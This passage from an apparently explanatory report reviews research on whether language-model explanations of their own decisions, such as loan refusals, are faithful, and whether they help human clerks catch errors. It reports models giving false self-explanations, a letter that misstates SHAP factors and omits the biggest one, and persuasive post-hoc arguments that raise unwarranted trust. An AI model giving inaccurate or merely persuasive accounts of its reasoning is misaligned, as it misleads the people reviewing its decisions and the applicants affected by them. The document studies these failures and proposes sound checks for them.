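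Results from ordinary conversations are less favourable. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a model did something unexpected, then edited the prompt to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Three tools that read a model's internal states, including sparse autoencoders, didn't help another AI model predict which edits would change such behaviour. When models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made specific claims that were often false.

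The difference between the two studies may come from their choice of cases. Mayne and colleagues used tables of features whose relevance is fairly obvious, while Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising cases, where a plausible reason is most likely to be wrong. Disputed loan refusals probably include many surprising cases.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change their behaviour. This worked much better, including on new kinds of prompt. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well, so the researchers found no sign that a model has privileged access to its own workings. They also point out that anyone who can query a model can make the edit and observe the result. Fully investigating one behaviour took them 5 to 15 edits and cost about $1 to $2. For a disputed loan, the bank should test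 such edits before it relies on the model's account of its own behaviour.

Another approach is to calculate SHAP or LIME values and have a language model put them into words. Pratama and Tseng built such a system with a small model of 2.7 billion parameters and examined one of its letters. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the ensemble put the risk of default at 94%. The letter listed the applicant's age, income and venture as reasons for the high risk, but according to the calculated values, all three lowered it. The letter omitted the size of the loan, which had by far the largest effect. One letter from a small model can't establish how often this happens, and a current model would probably do better. But the model had been instructed to use only the factors it received, so a bank can't assume that a careful prompt is enough.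 Pratama and Tseng suggest checking automatically that each factor in the letter was on the list, that it is correctly described as raising or lowering the risk, and that the most important factor appears.

### Experiments on people

A useful explanation helps a clerk accept more of the model's correct recommendations and reject more of its mistakes. If the clerk accepts more of both, the explanation is persuasive but does not help the clerk tell them apart.

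Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people eight difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of them wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw a different kind of explanation:

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
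|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but its figures show a weaker effect. People who saw traces accepted more of the correct answers and about as many of the wrong ones. People who saw arguments on both sides did best on wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of those, so the seven-point difference from the group that saw only the answer could easily be chance.

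More worryingly, participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace. A different model had written that argument afterwards to defend an answer it hadn't produced. People apparently judged the explanations by how well they read, which doesn't show whether they accurately describe how the AI reached its answer.

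Other experiments give mixed results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites conflicting earlier evidence. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations could increase overreliance on AI, while Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that they could help people use it more efficiently. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations improved appropriate reliance (following good advice and overriding bad) by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but found no evidence that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

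*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the best result, on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When people saw a language model's explanations, they agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers, up from 62.5% without explanations. They also correctly answered 47.5% of the questions the model got wrong, up from 27.5%. Their overall accuracy with explanations was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the model alone. The explanations produced no such gain on the study's other task.

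A likely reason for the LSAT result is that the questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Palod and colleagues' participants had no comparable way to check an argument about advanced physics. If this is right, the clerk would benefit most from an explanation that cites facts the clerk can look up. For example, the clerk can check "Car loan, €450 a month, from the credit report" against the applicant's bank statements, but "the applicant's overall financial profile indicates elevated risk" contains no specific fact to check.

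The bank could test whether explanations help its clerks catch mistakes by planting the same mistakes it might use to check their attention. Half the clerks would see only the recommendation, and the other half would also see an itemised explanation. If the clerks with explanations approve more recommendations but catch no more of the planted mistakes, the explanations are making the review worse.
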